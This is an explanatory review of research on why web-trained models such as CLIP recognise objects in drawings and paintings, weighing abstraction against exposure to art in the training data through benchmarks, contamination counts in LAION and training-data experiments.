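# Do Web-Trained Models Recognise Objects in Art by Abstraction or by Having Seen Art?

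## The two explanations and the tests used to compare them

For most of the 2010s, researchers trained neural networks to recognise objects, or name what an image shows, using ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "goldfish" and "acoustic guitar". Those networks became very good at recognising objects in photographs but remained poor at recognising the same things in drawings and paintings. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learns from web images and their captions. It recognised objects in art far more often than an ImageNet-trained network that was equally accurate on photographs.

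There are two main explanations for why web-trained models recognise objects in art. According to the abstraction explanation, CLIP and its successors learned concepts that do not depend on the manner of depiction, so their concept of "dog" covers a rough pencil sketch as well as a photograph. According to the coverage explanation, the web already contained a great deal of art, so models trained on it are familiar with drawings of dogs. Success on art is a reason to trust these models on other unfamiliar images if the abstraction explanation is right, but mainly a reason to trust them on art if the coverage explanation is right.

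### The cross-depiction problem

The difficulty of recognising an object whether it is photographed, painted or drawn is older than CLIP and is known as the cross-depiction problem. Cai, Corradi and colleagues (2015), in *The Cross-Depiction Problem*, assembled a test collection of 50 kinds of object, with roughly equal numbers of photographs and artworks of each. They trained a range of recognition methods on 30 images per class, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits.

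Nearly every method trained on photographs was less accurate on art. One classic approach, which counts small local patches and largely ignores their positions, scored 84% on photographs and 44% on artworks. A neural network pretrained on ImageNet fell from 97% to 73%. The exception was a model that represents an object as eight parts and the distances between them, which scored 85% on photographs and 83% on art. Cai and colleagues concluded that methods that rely on appearance lose accuracy when the style of depiction changes, while the spatial arrangement of parts carries over.

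They also measured how unreliable appearance is as a guide to an object's class. They scaled every picture to the same small square, reduced it to four numbers that capture the main differences between the pictures, and averaged these for each class, once for its photographs and once for its artworks. In about two thirds of comparisons, the two averages for a single class were further apart than the averages for two different classes in the same medium. A photographed horse, for example, tends to be closer to some other photographed object than to a painted horse. This explains why comparing raw pixels fails, but it doesn't show what a trained network might do with the same pictures.

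Another result from 2015 fits the coverage explanation. On the harder task of finding people in paintings across dozens of styles, a network tuned on photographs reached an average precision of 26 out of 100, while the same kind of network tuned on art reached 40.

Boulton and Hall's *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations* (2019) still found the drop four years later. They used a small collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on three of these and testing on the fourth. The strongest method they compared scored 91% on photographs and 59% on sketches. Their own networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, so photographs were not new to them in the way that sketches were. An ordinary network with its last layer frozen at random values did about as well as far more elaborate training schemes. They took this to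 mean that the problem was in what the networks represent, which was mostly texture, and that a better way of separating the classes would not fix it.

In *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing* (2024), Meyer, Kun and colleagues describe testing two detectors on "The Bull", a series of Picasso lithographs that runs from a lifelike animal to a handful of lines. In 2021 they ran a detector trained on photographs, which had no label for bulls, and it found a "cow" in three of the prints. In 2023 they tried GLIP, a detector trained on images paired with text, and it labelled every print a bull, including the most abstract. This test cannot separate the two explanations. GLIP could have recognised the bulls by abstraction, but the prints are famous and reproductions are easy to find online, so it may well have trained on some of them.

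### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a large batch of images from the web together with their captions.
2. Compute the list of numbers for each image and each caption, and score how similar every image is to every caption.
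3. For each image, convert its scores into probabilities across all the captions in the batch.
4. Adjust both networks so that the true caption becomes more probable, then do the same in the other direction, from captions to images.

If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, the probability in step 3 is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant, and training pushes up $p_{ii}$, the probability of the correct match. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's public account of the model, puts the task as picking an image's real caption out of 32,768 randomly sampled snippets of text.

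This procedure uses captions, with no explicit labels for object classes or styles. If one image has the caption "our dog on the beach" and another "pencil drawing of a dog", training pulls both towards text that contains the word "dog", which puts some pressure on the image network to find what the two have in common. The model could plausibly learn abstraction this way, but in this example it does so by training on a drawing of a dog.

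Once trained, the model can classify images without any labelled examples from the test task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text network encodes the sentences, the image network encodes the picture, and the model chooses the class whose sentence encoding is most similar to the picture's. A model tested this way may still have seen sketches of dogs during training.

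OpenAI acknowledges that the wording of these sentences affects the results, and testers now adapt it to the art. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a study of defences against deliberately altered images, uses "This is a sketch of a" followed by the class name for sketches, and "This is an artistic rendering of" for mixed art. The sketch prompt helps only if the model has learned to associate the word "sketch" with sketches, presumably from captioned examples.

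### The three test sets

Most of the evidence on art comes from three image collections. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, where the R stands for "renditions", meaning depictions such as paintings, cartoons or graphics. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DomainNet, named after "domain", the term for a group of images that share a manner of depiction.

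| Test set | Images | Classes | Manner of depiction | Main origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 | Paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos, toys, sculpture and others | Flickr |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | All 1,000 of ImageNet's | Black-and-white sketches | Google Images |
| DomainNet | About 0.6 million | 345 | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches, and photographs | Image search engines; an online drawing game |

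The two ImageNet offshoots fairly tested how the networks of their day handled unfamiliar material, because ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect only photographs. Researchers call such a test out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it differs from the training data in some stated respect. Whether an image is OOD depends on the training set, so a sketch of a dog that is OOD for a network trained on ImageNet may be ordinary for one trained on the web.

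Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R by searching for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid workers discarded the wrong results, and graduate students checked what remained. The 200 classes were chosen partly because art of them was easy to find, so ImageNet-R leans towards things people like to draw. A web-trained model has probably seen more art of those things, such as strawberries, than of radiators. Wang and colleagues covered every ImageNet class, including those that artists rarely draw. They searched for "sketch of" plus the class name, cleaned the results by hand, and added flipped and rotated copies to any class with fewer than 50 images.

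DomainNet's advantage is that all 345 classes appear in all six domains, so an experimenter can withhold one domain, or only the dogs from one domain, while keeping the rest. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours on the 1.2 million downloaded images, and Peng and colleagues kept about 423,500 of them. The quick drawings came separately, from players of the game "Quick, Draw!".

The line between photographs and art is less clear than these descriptions suggest. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) classifies images by texture. Images with fine-grained texture are natural, those with flat or simplified texture are renditions, and mixed cases are ambiguous. By that rule a photograph of a plush dog would probably be natural, though ImageNet-R deliberately includes plush toys. The paper reports that several test sets, including ImageNet-R,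 each had at least 5% of their images in the wrong category.

### The scores that started the argument

In 2021, OpenAI compared its best CLIP model with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet. The two models were equally accurate on ImageNet's own photographs.

| Test set | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
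| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |

The gap is 51 percentage points on ImageNet-R and 35 on ImageNet-Sketch. These figures are now historical, as larger models of the same kind have since passed 90% on ImageNet-R. Both sets are still used, for example in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026).

ImageNet-R has 200 classes to choose from, while ImageNet has 1,000, and the 200 exclude many of the hard distinctions, such as that between a Norwich and a Norfolk terrier. CLIP's ImageNet-R score therefore shouldn't be read as an improvement on its photograph score. Hendrycks and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 (a slightly smaller relative of ResNet-101) is right about 92% of the time on photographs of those same 200 classes and 36% of the time on ImageNet-R. So the drop in accuracy that CLIP largely avoided is even steeper than the table implies.

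### Effective robustness

Two models rarely match on photographs as neatly as in OpenAI's comparison, and a model that is better at everything will usually be better at sketches too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with this by separating robustness from general accuracy. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that, on several shifted test sets, accuracy on the standard set predicted accuracy on the shifted set very closely. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that prediction:

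$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is model $f$'s accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ is the baseline, which predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues put both accuracies on a logit scale, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line through the models without special robustness training.

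Suppose, with invented numbers, that this line predicts a score of 30% on sketches for a model that scores 75% on photographs, and 45% for a model that scores 85%. A large photograph-trained network that scores 85% on photographs and 45% on sketches has an effective robustness of zero, because its sketch score matches the prediction. A web-trained model that scores 75% on photographs and 58% on sketches has an effective robustness of 58 − 30 = 28 points.

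Effective robustness measures how far a model departs from the usual pattern, but not why. A model that had memorised the test sketches would have very high effective robustness. The natural shifts in the 2020 study were new photographs and video frames, with no paintings or sketches, and Taori and colleagues warned that the baseline may follow a different trend for other shifts. Applying the measure to art therefore requires fitting a new baseline for art.

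### A sketch of a dog

Before CLIP existed, the same set of experiments gave some support to both explanations. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave a network about ten times as many labelled images from a larger version of ImageNet, its error on ImageNet-R fell only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Training on about a billion Instagram images could help, but they noted that Instagram contains renditions and ImageNet excludes them, which fits the coverage explanation. But when they trained a network on heavily distorted copies of its photographs, with no art added, the error fell to 53.2% while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The distortions seem to have made the network rely less on natural texture, which is a modest step towards abstraction.

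Between these two explanations is a third possibility: a model might learn from photographs what dogs look like, learn from sketches of cats how sketching changes an object's appearance, and combine the two. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, ask whether CLIP, trained on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats, can recognise sketches of dogs. They call this compositional generalisation, meaning that the model correctly classifies a combination of object and domain that it never saw in training, having seen each separately. Domain generalisation means recognising objects in a domain that was absent from training.

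The three accounts can be distinguished by what was in the training data. In this example, the data always includes many photographs of dogs, and the test is a sketch of a dog.

| Art in the training data | Abstraction | Recombination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches of dogs | Success | Success | Success |
| Sketches of other things only | Success | Success | Poor result, since no sketch showed a dog |
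| Other kinds of art only, dogs included | Success | Poor result, since sketching is new | Depends on how much that art resembles sketches |
| None (photographs only) | Success | Poor result | Poor result, near the level of ImageNet-trained networks |

If a model's training data included sketches of dogs, its success at recognising them doesn't show which explanation is correct. The original CLIP's training data almost certainly included such images, since even a de-duplicated public web set of about 200 million images contains at least 16 million renditions. The 2021 scores that started the debate therefore cannot settle it.

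Training a model only on photographs is the hardest test of the abstraction explanation, but failure would not quite refute it, because a model may have to learn abstraction from art. Training on dogs in oil paintings, cartoons and clip art encourages a network to ignore whatever varies between them, so it might then recognise a dog in a sketch without ever having seen a sketch. Training only on photographs doesn't encourage this, because fur texture is enough to identify the dog. If this weaker version of the abstraction explanation is right, a model should fail on sketches after training only on photographs and succeed after training on other kinds of art. The coverage explanation could also account for that success if some of the art looked enough like sketches, as a cartoon with heavy outlines might. The result therefore does little to distinguish the two explanations until someone has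 examined how similar the training art is to sketches.

The coverage explanation makes a prediction only when read strictly, as the claim that a model needs to have seen art of the same object in much the same manner. A looser version also counts sketches of cats and horses as similar art, because they share their lines and blank backgrounds with sketches of dogs. But a model that uses sketches of cats to recognise sketches of dogs has done some recombining, so the looser version loses most of what distinguishes it from the abstraction explanation.

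Results are percentages, so success has to be measured against two reference points. One is the score of a model trained only on photographs, and the other is the score of a model whose training included sketches of dogs. The measure of success is how much of the gap between those scores the tested model closes. Kempf and colleagues make this comparison by keeping the test images the same while changing which domains and classes the model trains on.

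### Two kinds of contamination

Mayilvahanan and colleagues distinguish two ways training data can overlap with a test, which discussions of coverage often conflate. Sample contamination means that the training data contains copies or near copies of the test images. Domain contamination means that it contains other images in the same manner of depiction.

A sketch of a dog in ImageNet-Sketch came from a Google image search, so it was on the public web, and a later crawl for training data could easily have collected it again, perhaps resized or cropped. That would be sample contamination, and a model could benefit from it simply by memorising the picture. The same crawl would also have collected other people's sketches of other dogs. This is domain contamination, which helps more legitimately, by teaching the model how people draw dogs. Sample contamination is also a risk for ImageNet-R and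 most of DomainNet, whose images also came from the web.

The distinction determines what removing training images can prove. If a model retrained without any near copies of the test sketches still recognises those sketches, memorised pictures cannot be the explanation. But all the other sketches of dogs remain in the training data, and the coverage explanation requires only those.

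## Counts of art in web data and the link between similarity and accuracy

OpenAI has not released the images it trained CLIP on, so outsiders instead count the art in LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web images that other groups have used to train open versions of CLIP. It seems a fair substitute, because a CLIP model trained on it also learns to recognise art. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) compares two CLIP models of the same size. The one trained on LAION-400M scores 49% on ImageNet-Sketch and 73% on ImageNet-R, and OpenAI's scores 42% and 69%.

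### Sorting web images by texture

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed count. They used LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M with near duplicates removed. Its 199.7 million images were too many to label by hand, so they labelled a sample and trained classifiers to sort the rest.

One annotator labelled 19,000 randomly chosen images by correcting a rough classifier's guesses, at a rate of 750 to 1,000 images an hour. The annotator applied the texture-based rule and used a handbook for the awkward cases. A photograph with a watermark is still labelled natural. A blurred or altered photograph is labelled a rendition if it has lost much of its texture. A tattoo is labelled ambiguous when the hand or back under it is clearly visible, and so is a sculpture with real objects around it. Two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original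 93% of the time.

The classifiers are adapted CLIP models. One looks for natural images and the other for renditions, and an image counts as ambiguous when they disagree. In the strict setting, each classifier's confidence threshold is set so that 98% of the images it accepts in a validation sample are correct (98% precision). This threshold lowers recall, the share of true renditions that the classifier finds. Recall for renditions was 35% on the validation sample and 41% on a separate test sample. For example, all 1,000 of the DomainNet quick drawings that the annotator checked were renditions, yet the strict setting accepts only 34% of that domain.

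| Training set | Setting | Natural | Ambiguous | Rendition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | Strict | 28.4% | 63.7% | 7.9% |
| LAION-200M | Default | 60.7% | 25.4% | 13.9% |
| ImageNet | Strict | 36.0% | 63.6% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet | Default | 89.2% | 9.6% | 1.2% |

The share of renditions is 12 to 20 times higher in LAION-200M than in ImageNet. The difference in absolute numbers is far larger because LAION-200M is a much bigger set. By the strict count, LAION-200M has about 16 million renditions and ImageNet has about 5,000.

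Even 13.9% is probably too low for LAION-200M. The annotator labelled 4,978 of the 19,000 sampled images as renditions, which is 26%. Correcting the strict figure for the renditions it misses points the same way:

$$\frac{0.079 \times 0.98}{0.41} \approx 0.19 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.079 \times 0.98}{0.35} \approx 0.22.$$

By these rough estimates, the set has 40 to 50 million renditions. Many are not art in the everyday sense, because the category also includes infographics with stylised objects and illustrated book covers. Still, training a CLIP model on this data exposes it to a very large number of images with the flat or simplified textures of drawings.

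### Mixed test sets and realistic paintings

The same annotator labelled 1,000 images from each test set, which gives a measure of how mixed each one is.

| Test set | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 859 | 119 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 937 | 14 |
| DomainNet paintings | 101 | 795 | 104 |
| DomainNet infographics | 134 | 720 | 146 |
| DomainNet clip art | 48 | 933 | 19 |
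| DomainNet sketches | 24 | 942 | 34 |
| DomainNet quick drawings | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| DomainNet photographs | 836 | 111 | 53 |

About a fifth of the DomainNet paintings are not clear renditions. Some are natural images, which a network trained only on photographs can classify correctly without being able to recognise art, so its score on "paintings" will overstate that ability. The strict classifiers kept 36,020 of the 75,759 paintings for a cleaned version of the test.

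At the default setting, the classifiers label 9.8% of ImageNet-R as natural, but the annotator found only 2.2% to be natural. Most of the dataset's doubtful images are ambiguous, as expected given its tattoos and sculptures.

Some of the 101 "natural" paintings could be ordinary photographs that an image search returned and nobody removed. Others could be paintings detailed enough to keep the texture of the thing painted. Under the texture rule, an oil portrait is natural if it shows every hair of a fur collar and a rendition if it is loosely brushed.

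The rule made sense for its original purpose. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture, so the interesting test is whether a model can recognise objects without it, and a highly realistic painting doesn't test that. The rule is awkward for counting art because it leaves realistic paintings out of the total, and it may leave them in any training set that is supposed to contain only photographs. Among the DomainNet images that the annotator called renditions, the strict classifier also catches 74% of the sketches but only 60% of the paintings. The count of 16 million is therefore likely to be more complete for line drawings than for oil paintings.

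### Artists and art sites

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) studied image generators trained on LAION datasets of at least 2.3 billion images in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* To count an artist's works in the training data, they searched the captions for the artist's name, discarded images that didn't look like artworks, and compared the rest with known works by that artist. These checks matter because, across all the people and artists they searched for, only about 60% of images with the name in the caption showed that person or style.

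One count of web data found about 213,000 images for Van Gogh. It found 19 for Gustav Adolf Mossa under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa" alone, so a style that looks rare may only have an unexpected label. The same study estimated that a generator needs between 112 and 241 images of an artist's work to imitate the style. But a model might need fewer examples, or none, to recognise a horse painted in that style.

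Another count, by website, covers a subset of about 12 million images that a program had rated as attractive. Willison's *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* describes building the searchable database used for the count. According to 80 Level's *Exploring the Images Used to Train Stable Diffusion's AI*, almost half the images came from 100 sites. Pinterest supplied the most, and DeviantArt, where artists post their work, was another large source. Captions named the painter Thomas Kinkade more often than any other artist. A filter for attractive images may well favour paintings, so these proportions probably don't hold for LAION-400M as a whole. A site's name is also weak evidence of what is on it, since Pinterest carries photographs and recipes as well as art.

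These counts show that web data contains plenty of art, which the coverage explanation requires. They don't show that this art helps models recognise any particular object. For example, the 213,000 Van Goghs could include very few chairs.

### Near copies of the test images

For sample contamination, Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked in 2023 for near copies of the test images. They passed every image through a CLIP model and compared the resulting lists of numbers. For a test image $t$ and a training set $D$, its nearest-neighbour similarity is

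$$s(t) = \max_{x \in D} \frac{f(t)\cdot f(x)}{\lVert f(t)\rVert\,\lVert f(x)\rVert},$$

where $f$ is CLIP's image network. A score of 1 means that CLIP encodes some training image in the same direction as the test image. They counted two images as near copies when the distance between their encodings was below 0.05, which allows for a small shift or crop.

LAION-400M contained near copies of 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%), while ImageNet's training set contained near copies of 18 (0.04%). Of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R, LAION-400M contained near copies of 297 and ImageNet's training set 104. But ImageNet's training set contained near copies of 2.7% of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 0.1% for LAION-400M. So near copies also help ImageNet-trained networks a little on photographs.

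The copies are too few to explain CLIP's success on sketches. The LAION-trained CLIP beats an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 on ImageNet-Sketch by 22 points, 49% to 28%. Even if CLIP got every copied sketch right, and only because of the copy, removing the copies would lower its accuracy by 3.1 points, leaving a gap of about 19. The real drop is almost certainly smaller, because CLIP recognises plenty of sketches that have no copy.

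### Accuracy rises with similarity

Near copies are the extreme case of similarity between test and training images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues grouped test images by their similarity to the closest LAION image and measured a CLIP model's accuracy in each group. On ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy rose from 35% for sketches with nothing similar in LAION (a similarity score of about 0.38) to 69% for sketches with duplicates. Accuracy also rose with similarity on ImageNet-R and on ordinary photographs.

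This is what we would expect if the coverage explanation were right, but neither end of the scale fits it perfectly. The model still misclassifies nearly a third of the sketches that were in its training data, perhaps because their captions didn't name the object. Its 35% accuracy on sketches with no close match is also high, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes and the ResNet-101's average of 28% across the whole test set, including the easy sketches. Domain contamination may still explain the 35%.

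Later work found a weaker link between similarity and accuracy in a different setting. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, took a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, fine-tuned it on all but one of a collection's domains, and tested it on the domain left out. They split the test images at a similarity of 0.86 to the nearest LAION image. On DomainNet, accuracy was 61% for images with closer matches and 55% for the rest. On PACS, a small collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it was 97% and 96%, even though LAION-400M contained exact copies of some PACS images.

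A much better predictor of accuracy was how closely CLIP had matched an image to the text of its correct label before the extra training. Accuracy ran from almost zero for the worst-matched images to almost perfect for the best. This is less informative than it sounds, because CLIP classifies images by matching them to label text. Images it already matched well stayed easy, and Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about why it matched them well. The result does suggest that a similar picture in the training data is of limited use if the model never learned to connect it with the right word.

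### How often the data shows a concept

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied whole concepts instead of individual images. They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects such as "goldfish", from 27 test tasks, and counted how often each appeared in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million images. They counted an image only if its caption contained the word and an automatic tagger also found the concept in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators.

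For the CLIP models, accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{accuracy}(c) \approx a + b \log_{10} n(c),$$

where $n(c)$ is the number of training images that show concept $c$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and its data. Every tenfold increase buys about the same improvement. Going from 100 images of a goldfish to 1,000 helps roughly as much as going from 100,000 to a million.

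Frequent concepts also tend to have more training images that resemble the test images, and this similarity alone might have produced the trend. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed from LAION-200M the 50 million images most similar to the test sets and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear relation still held. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated images with captions, whose mix of concepts was quite different from the web's.

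They then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Across 40 CLIP models, accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, and the gap was smaller for larger models. Rarity may not be the only reason, since a wormsnake looks a lot like other small brown snakes and would be hard to name even with more examples.

This is good evidence that CLIP learns concepts slowly and from many examples, but we can learn little about art from it. The study counts how often each concept appears regardless of style, so a photograph of a dog and a woodcut of a dog each add one to the total for "dog". None of its 17 classification tests is a collection of sketches or paintings. The result is consistent with both explanations, since even a model with a fully abstract concept of a dog must have learned it from pictures of dogs.

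What the debate needs is a count of object and style together, such as the number of sketches of dogs. The totals for each can't supply it. If objects and styles were independent, the expected number of images of object $o$ in style $s$, in a set of $N$ images, would be

$$n(o,s) \approx \frac{n(o)\,n(s)}{N}.$$

But artists draw far more dogs than radiators, so the formula would underestimate the number of dog sketches and overestimate the number of radiator sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for which objects appear among their renditions and which among their natural images.

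There seems to be no published count of objects by style for LAION, though one could make a rough version by running an object tagger and the rendition classifier over its images. The nearest published work counts pairs of objects. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) adapts the counting method of Udandarao and colleagues to find test images whose objects each appear in the training data but never together. It reports that pretraining frequency predicts how well CLIP handles these new combinations. This lends some support to recombination, but combining a dog with a bicycle is a different task from combining a dog with a charcoal style.

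### Why the correlations cannot decide

Even if someone made that count and found that CLIP was most accurate on the objects people draw most often, the result would not establish the coverage explanation, because pictures with many similar images online are also easier to recognise.

The web has thousands of sketches of a whole dog standing alone, seen from the side on white paper, but few of a dog curled up in the corner of a crowded room. The side view is also easier to recognise, even for a model that learned its idea of a dog purely by abstraction. Accuracy would therefore rise with similarity to web images even if the model had learned nothing from the similar ones. Teterwak and colleagues found a hint of this in their own data. In four of their five collections, CLIP matched images to their labels better when the object was larger.

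Researchers used CLIP itself to measure similarity, which adds to the problem. If CLIP fails to represent an unusual sketch well, it may place the sketch far from everything else, giving it a low similarity score and a wrong label for the same reason. If CLIP does have an abstract concept of a dog, it will tend to place a dog sketch near other pictures of dogs, which raises the similarity scores of the sketches it recognises. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the measurement with a larger model and got similar scores, but that model was another CLIP trained on LAION-400M.

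A useful check would be to test a network trained only on ImageNet on the same sketches. That network has never seen LAION's drawings, so if it also did better on the sketches with close LAION matches, the matches could not be the cause of its better accuracy. Comparing the two models' slopes would help estimate how much of CLIP's 34-point rise comes from those sketches being easier to recognise.

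Even so, that would correct for only one confounding factor. Verma and colleagues faced the same difficulty with artists' styles, and note that the proper test is to train models on different numbers of examples and compare them. They estimate that this would cost about $10 million for a single style in an image generator, so they used correlations instead. CLIP costs much less to retrain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained about 28 small CLIP models in roughly 8,000 hours of processor time, some of them on data without the renditions.

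## Changing the data source and removing images that resemble the test set

CLIP trained on a different kind of image than ImageNet-trained networks did. It also trained on about 300 times as many images, learned from captions instead of class labels, and used a different training objective. Any of these differences might explain its accuracy on art, so researchers first had to find out how much the images themselves mattered.

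### Captions and labels for the same photographs

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the source of its images, the captions, the wording of the test sentences, and the contrastive objective, which trains a model to tell matching image-caption pairs from mismatched ones. They ruled out size because earlier studies had found that training on a random fraction of a dataset lowers accuracy on standard and shifted test sets together, which leaves effective robustness unchanged.

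To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and labels. ImageNet has only labels, but many of its photographs came from Flickr, where people had posted them with titles, descriptions and tags. The researchers used an old list of ImageNet's web addresses to find 642,147 Flickr images in the standard classes. They kept those in the usual training set and discarded any with offensive text. The resulting collection, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 photographs, each with a class label and its original Flickr text. For 94% of them, the text contains the class name.

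They then trained two models with the same image network, one on the captions using CLIP's method and the other on the labels. They also trained models on random fractions of the data.

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, with captions | 31.5% | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| All images, with captions and OpenAI's text network | 38.3% | 15.5% | 5.0% |
| All images, with labels | 48.7% | 21.6% | 10.8% |
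| 30% of the images, with labels | 29.3% | 10.8% | 3.6% |

The model trained on all the labels did better than the caption-trained model at everything, including photographs, so a fair comparison needs models with similar accuracy on photographs. A model trained with labels for only 30% of the images roughly matched the caption-trained model on ImageNet and did about as well on both collections of art, so the captions added no effective robustness.

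Using OpenAI's text network, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy on both photographs and art, but a label-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about the same on art. Training the text network on captions that include the word "sketch" seems to help little when the image network has been trained on hardly any sketches.

The wording of the test sentences didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred variations. Some raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate overall, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Several contrastive methods that learn from images alone also produced little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet.

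Changing the training images made a large difference. YFCC-15M is a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, and models trained on it have more effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet. To find out whether this depended on language, Fang and colleagues trained a network on the YFCC images without text, using SimCLR, a method that learns by matching two altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned the network on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

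Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its more diverse training images. This doesn't settle whether CLIP recognises objects in art by abstraction or by having seen art, because "more diverse" could mean more art or more varied photographs. ImageNet also contains almost no art, so the ImageNet-Captions experiment could hardly show whether captions help a model connect a drawing of a dog with a photograph of one.

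### What detailed captions may add

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* that captions do contribute to robustness if they are detailed enough. Suppose nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass. A network trained on labels tends to rely on the grass, because it looks much the same in every picture while cows vary in shape and colour. CLIP must also match each cow with its own caption rather than another cow's, so it has to represent how cows differ.

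They prove this for a simplified linear model with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each image has a core feature $z_{\text{core}}$ (the cow) and a spurious feature $z_{\text{spu}}$ (the background). The core feature varies around its class value with variance $\sigma^2$. In training, the background agrees with the class with probability $p$. After training, the model's score for class $y$ is approximately

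$$\text{score}(y) \approx (1+\sigma^2)\, y\, z_{\text{core}} + (2p-1)\, y\, z_{\text{spu}}.$$

If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $p$ is close to 1, the cow counts about twice as much as the background. On test images whose background no longer predicts the class, this model is right at least 81% of the time. The best possible score is 85%, and a label-trained model gets at most 67%. But if every caption is only the word "cow", with no description of the animal, the $\sigma^2$ term disappears and the cow counts no more than the background.

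Their second argument applies more directly to art. Suppose every photograph labelled "tree" shows green leaves, but some photographs of wolves have bare trees in the background. If the captions mention those trees, the model can learn that trees need not be green. Similarly, captions such as "pencil drawing of a cat" might teach a model that missing fur texture is a feature of drawings, whatever the animal. This would be a form of recombination and would still require some drawings in the training data.

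The experiments on real images are weaker evidence. Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of CLIP's image and text networks, which they kept fixed. Replacing the captions with plain labels made the results less robust on average across six test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. But the fixed networks had already learned from OpenAI's web data, so we can learn little from the experiment about how they came to recognise art.

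These results are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues. Flickr text often describes the picture poorly. For example, one photograph of a rocking chair in ImageNet-Captions is titled "SILENT ROCKER". The theory predicts that captions help little when they leave out what an object looks like.

### Comparing and mixing web sources

If the images matter most, changing their source should change what a model is good at. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources of captioned images: LAION, Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-image site Shutterstock, and Conceptual Captions, a collection from assorted web pages. Each source supplied 5 to 15 million images.

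No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, while Shutterstock, LAION and Conceptual Captions led on ImageNet-R. Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects from odd angles and in unexpected places. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) similarly reports that neither of two training sets always produced the more robust model when the changes were narrower, such as those in an object's shape or pattern.

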